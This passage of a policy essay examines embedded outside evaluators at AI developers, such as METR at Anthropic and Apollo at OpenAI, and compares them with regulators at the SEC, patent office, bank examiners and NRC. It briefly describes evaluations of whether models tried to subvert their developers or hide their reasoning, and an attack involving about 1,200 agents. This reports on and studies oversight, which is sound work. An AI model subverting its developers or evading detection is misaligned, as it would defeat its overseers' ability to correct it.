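| 1.9 times | Central estimate from the index | 23 months |
| 2.8 times | High end of the index's confidence interval | 34 months |
| 3 times | High end of METR's overall judgement | 36 months |

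METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in the index. It covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it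 received more detailed information.

That admission is useful evidence about embedding, because the early information from Anthropic had supported several different conclusions, and a team that left after a week would have settled on one of them.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its overall conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether a finding depended on that material. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

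McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This argument is reasonable, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor. Thezvi suggested that Congress should subpoena the full report. Having a second group of evaluators read it confidentially would be a less drastic check.

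### What people had expected

METR's assessment allows a rough comparison of judgements before and after access to Anthropic's internal evidence. METR explained that a large acceleration in Anthropic's overall progress would have been surprising, because research tends to get harder and depends on the supply of computing power. After seeing the evidence, most of the staff on the project thought the pace had roughly doubled, although they still disagreed with one another. Thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

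Others had been less sceptical. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and in July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used that figure to estimate that AI tools had more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher achieved. Kwa noted that colleagues disagreed with him. His estimate is also for a different quantity, since doubling each researcher's output does not double the company's progress if experiments still have to wait for computing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold increase in the effective speed of staff very unlikely. For the same reason, this is compatible with a doubling in the pace of progress and does not conflict with METR's result.

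METR had particular reason to doubt Anthropic's account. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's previous risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. With access, METR could use data to resolve some of that doubt, and its estimate was close to what Anthropic was already publishing. Thezvi mentions two of the company's technical reports on new models from the preceding weeks, which estimated speed-ups of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 times was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, and both earlier figures fall within its confidence interval. Outsiders who trusted Anthropic's figures would therefore have been about right, but they would have had no good way of knowing that without METR's work.

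This comparison is a weak test of embedding. METR does not appear to have published formal forecasts before it started, and thezvi's account of what people expected is second-hand. The facts also changed during the 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, one unreleased model finished training in August or September and another in September or October. Some of the sceptics might have changed their minds without access once Anthropic released those models.

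There is some evidence against capture. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

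Anthropic had some reason to welcome METR's finding, however. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and rapid progress may attract investors as much as it alarms safety researchers. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that hurt the company both commercially and politically would be a better test of METR's independence.

### The terms at Anthropic

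Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September, and Anthropic announced its first arrangements over the next few weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between how well evaluators and Anthropic's own staff understand the company's systems.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the negotiations over terms, that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from being embedded at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

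NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* summarises the three levels of access for outside evaluators that Anthropic described on 15 October. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. Those at the third have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the first level, and six METR staff are at the third.

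The METR team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. Customer data, legally privileged material and model designs are off limits. Anthropic is cautious about the designs because the evaluators may also work with other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when a question really depends on them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

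The arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is different, because Anthropic will pay for it. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It also admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the same announcement says pooled or government funding would be better. Those options are closer to the central fund in Gujarat, but someone has to set them up first.

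### The terms at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September.

Apollo has published the most detail about its agreement. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether models have tried to do so in testing or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

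| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI selects whom the team can speak to |
| Material withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, usually model design | Whatever OpenAI considers infeasible or risky to share, or its intellectual property |
| Findings | No veto; redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
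| What staff say | No special rule announced | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| Right to object | May dispute redactions publicly | May explain how redactions or a refusal to confirm limit the conclusions |

The rule about conversations matters most for learning how a company works. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a check because of a deadline, and nobody wrote this down. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal but not what she said. The rule has a fair reason, since one employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. But unwritten constraints are mainly what outsiders hope to learn about from conversations, and they rarely leave independent evidence.

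The other three agreements also vary. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would cover less than METR proposed in October. Goodfire will have "deep access", which nobody has defined, and will use its own software to monitor training and help fix undesirable behaviour. An assessor that helps to improve a model may find it awkward to report later that the model is unsafe. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which may have affected the article's tone, but the published terms support most of these points.

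### What the evaluators asked for

Two months before OpenAI signed, evaluators and researchers had set out what they considered the minimum. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for five things:

- Evaluators should control what they write, and should have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.
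- Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only time-limited redactions for a few purposes, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, through lawsuits or by cutting their funding.
- Evaluators should have the access of a senior employee who does similar risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

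METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to meeting the last condition, although the limits on model design go beyond the letter's exception for customers' and other third parties' data. OpenAI's selection of the staff whom Apollo may interview is harder to reconcile with that condition. Accenture has trouble meeting the first condition because it announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses use Claude. The letter does not forbid companies from paying their evaluators, so it is weaker on this point than the system that worked in Gujarat. Some of the signatories run or work for organisations that do embedded evaluations, so they also have an interest in how much access companies grant.

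Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that, even with access, evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. It proposes that developers make explicit safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. This keeps the work manageable and makes missing evidence easier to notice. But evaluators may spend their time on the claims a developer has chosen to make and overlook a danger the developer has not considered.

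### Learning about cost and feasibility

Anthropic and OpenAI designed these programmes to check claims about safety. Nobody appears to have tested whether embedded evaluators also become better at predicting what a measure will cost or whether a company can carry it out, so any such benefit is an inference.

Embedding outside researchers could plausibly improve the estimates used in theoretical analysis. METR saw how much computing went to different areas of training. Similar figures could help to settle the question in Gan's economic model of whether safety research should take its computing from customers or from capability research. An evaluator who watches a release will also learn which teams have to approve a safeguard and which of them are short of staff. She could then estimate the chance that each team agrees more accurately than an outsider who might assume 95%.

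Side effects on users would be harder to see. Anthropic's METR team cannot look at customer data, so it could read refused biology queries only if the company prepared an anonymous sample. The team also sees how just one large company works. A safeguard that Anthropic can run with a team of 20 might be impossible for a developer with 50 employees, and a policy researcher who had spent six months at Anthropic could easily forget this.

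### Too few people, too close and too easily removed

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of experience with them. He expects the METR staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week.

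The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports Krell. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and Greenblatt spent six days in total at OpenAI. Even if they had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven minutes for each of the roughly 1,200 agents involved. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

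A small team can still answer a narrow question, as METR tried to do in its 11 weeks on research acceleration. The JPMorgan case suggests that where evaluators are placed matters as well as how many there are. But even when a team answers its narrow question, readers learn little about the parts of the company that nobody examined, and they may take the presence of evaluators as reassurance about the whole company.

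Social ties are harder to regulate than financial ones. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although its *Featured Research* says that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the team that evaluates it. Neither rule covers friendships, former colleagues or the hope of a future job. The field is small. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Karnofsky worked with METR before he joined Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who know how an evaluation can go wrong. Admitting several organisations, as the open letter recommends, is a more practical safeguard, provided that they do not all recruit from the same circle.

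The companies can also end these arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI have made public promises and signed a voluntary accord at the White House, so expelling an evaluator after a critical report would be embarrassing. Declining to renew a four-month agreement would attract less attention. A nuclear plant cannot turn away the NRC's inspectors, because federal rules require it to admit them. Legislators could impose a similar duty on AI developers, but they would also have to decide who chooses and pays the evaluators. The factories in Gujarat were legally required to have audits, and their auditors still reported false readings.

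## Moving people between research, industry and government

An embedded evaluator still belongs to another organisation and eventually returns to it. Governments, research groups and companies can also gain practical knowledge by hiring people from one another. Some of the laboratories that Collins studied learned to build a TEA laser by taking on someone from a laboratory that had one.

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organisation for a fixed term. The secondee brings recent knowledge of her employer and returns with knowledge of the host, but her employer will decide her next promotion. Someone who moves permanently brings the same knowledge and has no tie to her old employer unless she keeps shares in it, though she may already be thinking about her next job. An agency can also rotate its inspectors among the organisations they cover, without changing their employer.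 An inspector can then compare the new site with others he has seen and has less time to grow close to its staff, but he has to learn how it works from the beginning.

### Lawyers who left the SEC

Critics call movement between a regulator and the companies it oversees the "revolving door". Economists have predicted both that officials who hope to move to industry may go easy on future employers and that they may enforce the rules strictly to show their skill.

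The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, loses many lawyers to private firms, some of which defend companies against the SEC. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. The researchers measured each lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the company's chief executive.

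SEC lawyers who later joined law firms obtained higher damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but did not differ in how often their cases led to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. Those who joined firms that often opposed the SEC were tougher on all three measures. When the future employer ranked at the 75th percentile for opposing the SEC instead of the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely and the chief executive was 7.4% more likely to face charges.

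On a few measures, however, lawyers who went on to join these specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington near senior SEC officials, or if their next firm already employed many former SEC staff.

The study could not cover cases that the SEC investigated and dropped, because the agency does not release data on them. A lawyer could do a future employer's client a much larger favour by never bringing a case. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before any case reached litigation.

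Governments that hire AI specialists will also want to know whether recruits from industry are more lenient towards it. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest, but they did not study senior officials. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and look for a different risk of capture. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarises their concern as cultural bias that the heads of SEC divisions may bring with them.

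### Patent examiners and their future employers

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications. Within each technical unit, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so an examiner cannot choose easy applications from a firm she likes.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, or roughly 8 to 12 extra grants per 100 applications.

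Two further results make it less likely that examiners approved a firm's applications and later joined it simply because they admired its work. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped for a job, and they favoured their future employers most in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The patents they granted to those employers later received 21 to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that weaker applications were getting through.

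The SEC and patent studies may have different results partly because they used different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed, so they could easily have missed a lawyer who was tough in general but lenient with one firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms.

SEC lawyers and patent examiners also have different incentives. Court cases are public, and a firm that defends companies against the SEC has good reason to hire a lawyer who has beaten such companies. Refusing a patent mainly annoys the firm that filed the application, and busy supervisors approve most decisions by junior examiners with little scrutiny.

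If the same holds in AI, an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has an incentive to be rigorous in published reports, where the developer can see her skill. She has more reason to be lenient in decisions outsiders never see, such as which worrying result to stop investigating.

Favouritism and good judgement can also go together. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite Elisabeth Kempf's study of credit rating analysts, which found that those who later joined firms they had rated were slightly generous to those firms but more accurate overall.

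### Bank regulators' careers

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied careers instead of individual decisions, using 34,064 CVs of current and former American bank regulators from a professional networking site. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if officials earned jobs at banks by going easy on them.

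This fits the idea that officials enforce rules strictly to show their skill, but Lucca and colleagues also suggest a less flattering explanation, "regulatory schooling". Officials may favour complicated rules because private employers will later pay for people who understand them. Someone who helped write a long AI reporting rule could similarly expect developers to want her advice on complying with it.

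Lucca and colleagues warn that their test is crude, since a favour by one official to one bank would not show up in total numbers of departures. Their figures are better evidence of how hard it is to keep staff. About 88% of regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The most educated regulators left soonest, and departures rose when the economy was doing well. An AI agency could therefore expect to lose its best specialists during a boom, when it may need them most.

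### The same bank under two examiners

Changing the examiner on a schedule also shows how much a rating depends on who gives it. This is normally hard to measure because American banks can choose between a state and a national charter, which gives them some choice of regulator. If one regulator gives better ratings than another, it may be more lenient or it may have attracted healthier banks.

A 1994 law led to a way around this problem. To spare state-chartered banks from two examinations in the same year, federal and state examiners began to take turns, usually every 12 or 18 months. The turns follow the calendar, regardless of the bank's condition. Over many banks and years, the banks that federal and state examiners see should therefore be in the same condition on average, and any lasting difference in ratings comes from the examiners.

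In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave each bank between 1996 and 2010. The ratings run from 1 (best) to 5.

| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Both groups applied the same rules. They differed most in rating a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Some banks also seem to have tidied up their accounts before a federal visit, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. The schedule applied only to fairly healthy banks, mostly small ones, so the gap may differ at large or failing banks.

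The schedule shows that the examiners disagreed but not which of them was right. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks failed more often in states whose examiners were lenient compared with federal ones, which suggests that those examiners were too soft. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings, because states differ in many other ways. State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the revolving door caused the leniency.

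Taking turns also made supervision more lenient than it had been when federal and state examiners both oversaw a bank all the time. A government that alternated between AI evaluators to save money might likewise lose the constant attention of the stricter one.

A similar schedule in AI would take much longer to produce an answer. Assessing five developers twice a year would yield only ten comparisons annually, and the models would change between visits. Asking two teams to assess the same model independently would be faster but cost about twice as much.

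### Limits on how long an inspector may stay

Agencies also move inspectors to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. When the NRC first stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants in 1978, it planned to move them after three years. It has since extended the limit three times.

The argument against short stays is that inspectors need a long time to learn a plant, because nuclear plants differ in design and in how their owners run them. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* (1983) reports that resident inspectors generally said they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a site. Some noticed isolated faults early on but took a couple of years to recognise that these formed a pattern. The table shows how much of a full stay an inspector would spend learning the plant.

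| Limit on stay | Introduced | Share spent learning, if it takes 1 year | Share spent learning, if it takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1978 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 years | 1981 | 20% | 40% |
| 7 years | Phased in from 1998 | 14% | 29% |
| 10 years | 2025 | 10% | 20% |

Many inspectors left well before the limit. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, reported that resident inspectors had been at their current site for 1.4 years on average, and senior ones for 2.1 years. In the 1997 financial year, 39 of about 175 left the programme. Many of those on duty were still learning their plant, by the inspectors' own estimate of how long that takes.

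Forced moves make it harder to keep staff. GAO reported that 17% of the NRC's reactor operations inspectors left in about a year when the agency began sending regional staff to live near plants, up from 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who expected such a move. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) gives "continued difficulty" in filling the posts as the reason the NRC raised the limit to ten years. The agency also ordered a later assessment of recruitment and retention, but the order does not mention checking whether inspectors become less objective.

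Nobody seems to know how much protection these limits provide. Callan thought the five-year limit appeared to have helped, but gave no measurements. GAO noted that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, though the NRC had limited ways to test for it. Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator had not identified any case of lost objectivity. The inspectors may have stayed objective, or the regulator may not have noticed when they did not. If capture can set in within three weeks, as one of Beim's interviewees at the New York Fed claimed, even a three-year limit is far too long to prevent it.

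Agencies can give inspectors a fresh view without moving them permanently. GAO suggested changing an inspector's supervisor every three years and lending inspectors to other plants for about two weeks. One inspector said that seeing other plants helped him judge whether his own was clean. NRC (2026) rules for fuel-cycle facilities, which include factories that make nuclear fuel, require resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. A new inspector also typically overlaps with the outgoing one for about three months, during which the outgoing inspector can point out things that nobody has written down.

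An AI agency could copy the handover more easily than the ten-year stay. METR's team spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic, and Apollo's will spend four months at OpenAI. With stays this short, losing what a team has learned about a company is probably a bigger risk than letting the team stay too long. Sending one or two members of the previous team back with the next one would preserve some of that knowledge.

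### Who has moved in AI

Many people who assess AI models used to build them. Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI until January 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project under Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher. In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its British counterpart recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic in 2025.

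Legislatures mostly borrow specialists through fellowships. Since 2016 the non-profit TechCongress has placed technologists in American congressional offices, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Fellows give an office technical knowledge that it could not otherwise afford, but an outside funder often pays them. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to leading AI companies, was funding Horizon's fellows. Horizon denied that its funders influenced the fellows' work. A fellow who has studied AI policy but never run a model can offer an office analysis but not a practitioner's knowledge.

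American law makes it easy for universities and many non-profit organisations to lend staff to federal agencies, for up to two years at first and four in total. Companies cannot use this scheme, so an engineer at an AI company who wants to spend a year in government usually has to resign or find another programme.

Shares can give someone a financial interest in a former employer after she leaves. If a former engineer still owns $2 million of a developer's stock, and a rule she recommends cuts the company's value by 5%, she loses $100,000. If she worked in the executive branch, she would have to sell the shares, obtain a waiver or stay out of the decision, because American criminal law generally bars officials there from working on matters that affect their own finances. That law does not cover congressional staff.

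Companies can also restrict what former employees say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, so a former employee may know why a proposed audit would fail but be unable to explain it.

Cooling-off rules restrict what officials may do after they leave government. For a year after leaving, senior SEC officials may not appear before the agency on a client's behalf. But POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that they can still advise their new colleagues behind the scenes. In Britain, Rishi Sunak, who set up the AI institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that reviewed such appointments told him not to lobby the government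 for two years after leaving office, a period that ended in July 2026.

A narrower rule may suit AI evaluators better. For one year, American law bars senior bank examiners from taking a paid job at a bank they were responsible for, but it lets them work elsewhere in the industry. Even this rule might deter applicants in a field with so few large employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism among patent examiners, but they warn that their results do not by themselves justify restrictions on later jobs. Such restrictions could discourage talented people from joining an agency, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

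No published study appears to have evaluated whether former developer staff give governments better advice than other specialists do. The studies of lawyers, patents and banks mostly measure how strict officials are, and do not test whether officials who once worked in industry predict the cost or side effects of a rule more accurately.

### How quickly a former insider's knowledge goes out of date

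A nuclear inspector's knowledge of a plant can remain useful for years because the plant changes slowly, but AI companies change their practices much faster. For example, an engineer who left Anthropic in October 2024 for a two-year government job would have missed several changes in the company's practices.

| Date | Change at Anthropic | Time since she left |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards | 7 months |
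| February 2026 | Dropped its commitment to pause | 16 months |
| August 2026 | Narrowed the biology classifier it had launched with Fable 5 | 22 months |
| October 2026 | Gave METR staff access similar to an employee's | 24 months |

By the end of her term she could not say from experience how much a current classifier costs to run or how often it refuses harmless requests. If she told a minister that Anthropic had promised to pause when its safeguards fell behind, she would be describing a policy that no longer existed. Christiano's case is more extreme. More than three years passed between his leaving OpenAI and joining the American institute, and both ChatGPT and the first scaling policies appeared in that time. He had kept up by working on evaluations of newer models, but that is different from working inside a developer.

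Other knowledge should last longer. The engineer would still know that a safeguard needs several busy teams to agree, that release dates shape what gets tested, and that a written procedure may differ from what people do. These lessons would help her ask good questions about a company whose current tools she had never used.

Like Collins with gravitational waves, she could probably fill a gap in her technical knowledge with a short conversation, but would find it harder to keep track of whose judgement to trust. Regular talks with former colleagues would help, though she may also come to share their view of the rules she is writing.

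A new official also needs time to learn how government works. If that takes a year, someone who joins a ministry from a company for a two-year term will have little idea how to use her knowledge of the company until the second year, when that knowledge is ageing. Pairing her with an experienced official from the first day would help her use it while it is still current.

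## Review of proposals and reports by practitioners and outside specialists

In a practitioner review, people with operational experience examine a proposal before it is adopted or revised. Reviewers need only the document, whereas embedding and rotation require people to move. Governments have long run such reviews, so there is more evidence about them than about embedding in AI companies.

### Choices that shape a review

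Suppose a ministry wants AI companies to keep complete logs of their agents' actions for five years so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. An economist who reads the draft will probably ask what the storage costs. A security engineer will notice that the logs contain passwords and customers' files, which makes them worth stealing. If the ministry sends the draft only to economists, it may never learn about this security risk.

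Extra reviewers help most when they have different backgrounds. If five people each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one will spot it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). Five engineers from the same team would tend to miss the same flaws, so together they might do little better than one.

Reviewers also need the full draft to find the problem with the passwords, which a summary promising "secure logging" would hide. Timing matters because a ministry can still abandon the archive before the minister announces it, but afterwards it will probably only shorten the five-year period. Reviewers who wait until the rule is in force will know more about its effects, but companies will already have built the archive.

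Finally, review processes differ in whether the author has to answer reviewers' comments. The Cumbrian farmers correctly predicted that fencing would ruin the bentonite trial, but the scientists could ignore them. An author who must reply in writing has to give a reason for rejecting a comment, and other people can then judge that reason.

### Whose comments change American rules

American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones when they issue the final version. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

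In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 mostly low-profile rules from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more regulation or less, then looked at how the rule changed. Businesses sent more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to move their rules in the direction businesses wanted, and other commenters had no comparable effect.

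Agencies may have listened to businesses because businesses knew what the rules would involve, or because they could sue and had allies in Congress. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, since it measured the direction of each change, not whether the rule improved. An open consultation on AI safety could well follow the same pattern, with developers submitting the most comments and getting most of the changes.

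From the 1980s some agencies went further and negotiated draft rules with companies, campaigners and other affected groups before publishing them. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits. Cary Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997) found that it did neither. The EPA took roughly three years to produce a rule with or without negotiation, and opponents challenged six of its 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher share than for its significant rules in general. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the method, replied that Coglianese had miscounted the time and that several of the lawsuits were minor. Agencies also chose which rules to negotiate, so the negotiated rules may have differed from the others from the start.

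The speed of rule-making and the number of lawsuits are poor measures of whether the negotiators learned anything. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin later interviewed people who had taken part in negotiated and conventional EPA rule-making, and those from the negotiations reported learning more. Self-reports are weak evidence, but learning is closer to what an AI policy analyst would hope to gain than faster rules or fewer lawsuits.

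Since 1996 the EPA and OSHA have had to consult small firms before proposing a rule that would significantly affect many of them, and a 2010 law extended the requirement to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A panel of officials collects advice from the firms' representatives and reports within 60 days. In 1998 GAO reviewed the first five panels and found that officials and small firms generally thought them worthwhile, though some wanted changes to the timing and the materials.

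The owner of a firm with 20 employees can tell such a panel that nobody at the firm has time to fill in a proposed form, and can do so while the agency can still drop the form. Small AI developers could benefit from a similar opportunity, since they can't afford the lobbyists that large developers employ. But the panels give early access only to those who would bear a rule's cost, so workers whom an OSHA rule would protect have to wait for the public comment period.

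### The cryptographers and the spare key

Specialists sometimes review a proposal without being invited. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held a copy of every chip's key. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed in order to find the right key, and the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took 65,536 (2^16) attempts on average, or less than an hour on the equipment he tested. The call would still be encrypted, and investigators could not find the key to decode it.

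Officials then proposed schemes in which companies or other third parties would hold the keys. In 1997 Blaze and ten other specialists, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They examined what the government's requirements would involve in practice, leaving aside whether the police should have access. Key holders would have to produce a key within two hours, day or night, without the user's knowledge. Many employees would therefore need quick access to the keys, and a criminal could bribe or deceive any of them. The system would also have to serve millions of users and thousands of police forces, and nobody had experience running anything like it securely.

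The American government gave up on key escrow and relaxed its export controls on encryption in 2000. Apple and other companies later extended encryption in their products, and from 2014 American and British officials again asked for access to encrypted data. Fifteen specialists, including most of the 1997 group, replied with *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They pointed out that modern systems often discard each key after use, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. A company that had to decrypt old messages for the police would lose this protection. The paper also described how intruders in Greece had taken over the wiretapping function of Vodafone's network in 2004 and 2005 and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

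James Comey, then the FBI's director, said he was not sure the companies had really tried to find a solution. In 2018, two British intelligence officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, suggested a specific one, in which a provider could secretly add an investigator to a conversation without changing the encryption. Critics objected that the app would have to mislead its users about who was listening, which would undermine a check that everyone relies on.

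The specialists' objections have held up well. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several US telecoms companies, and the intruders reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The breach does not prove that a safe design is impossible, but no government has yet produced one that answers the two reports. Cryptographers have no special authority on whether catching more criminals is worth the security risk, and many of them had strong political views about it.

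They could do this work from outside because the government had published its requirements and the flaws followed from the requirements themselves. A review of a company's staffing or release deadlines would have needed information that only the company had.

### Drafting the EU's code for general-purpose AI

In the European Union, analysts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models and practitioners reviewed it. The voluntary code describes how companies that provide these models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

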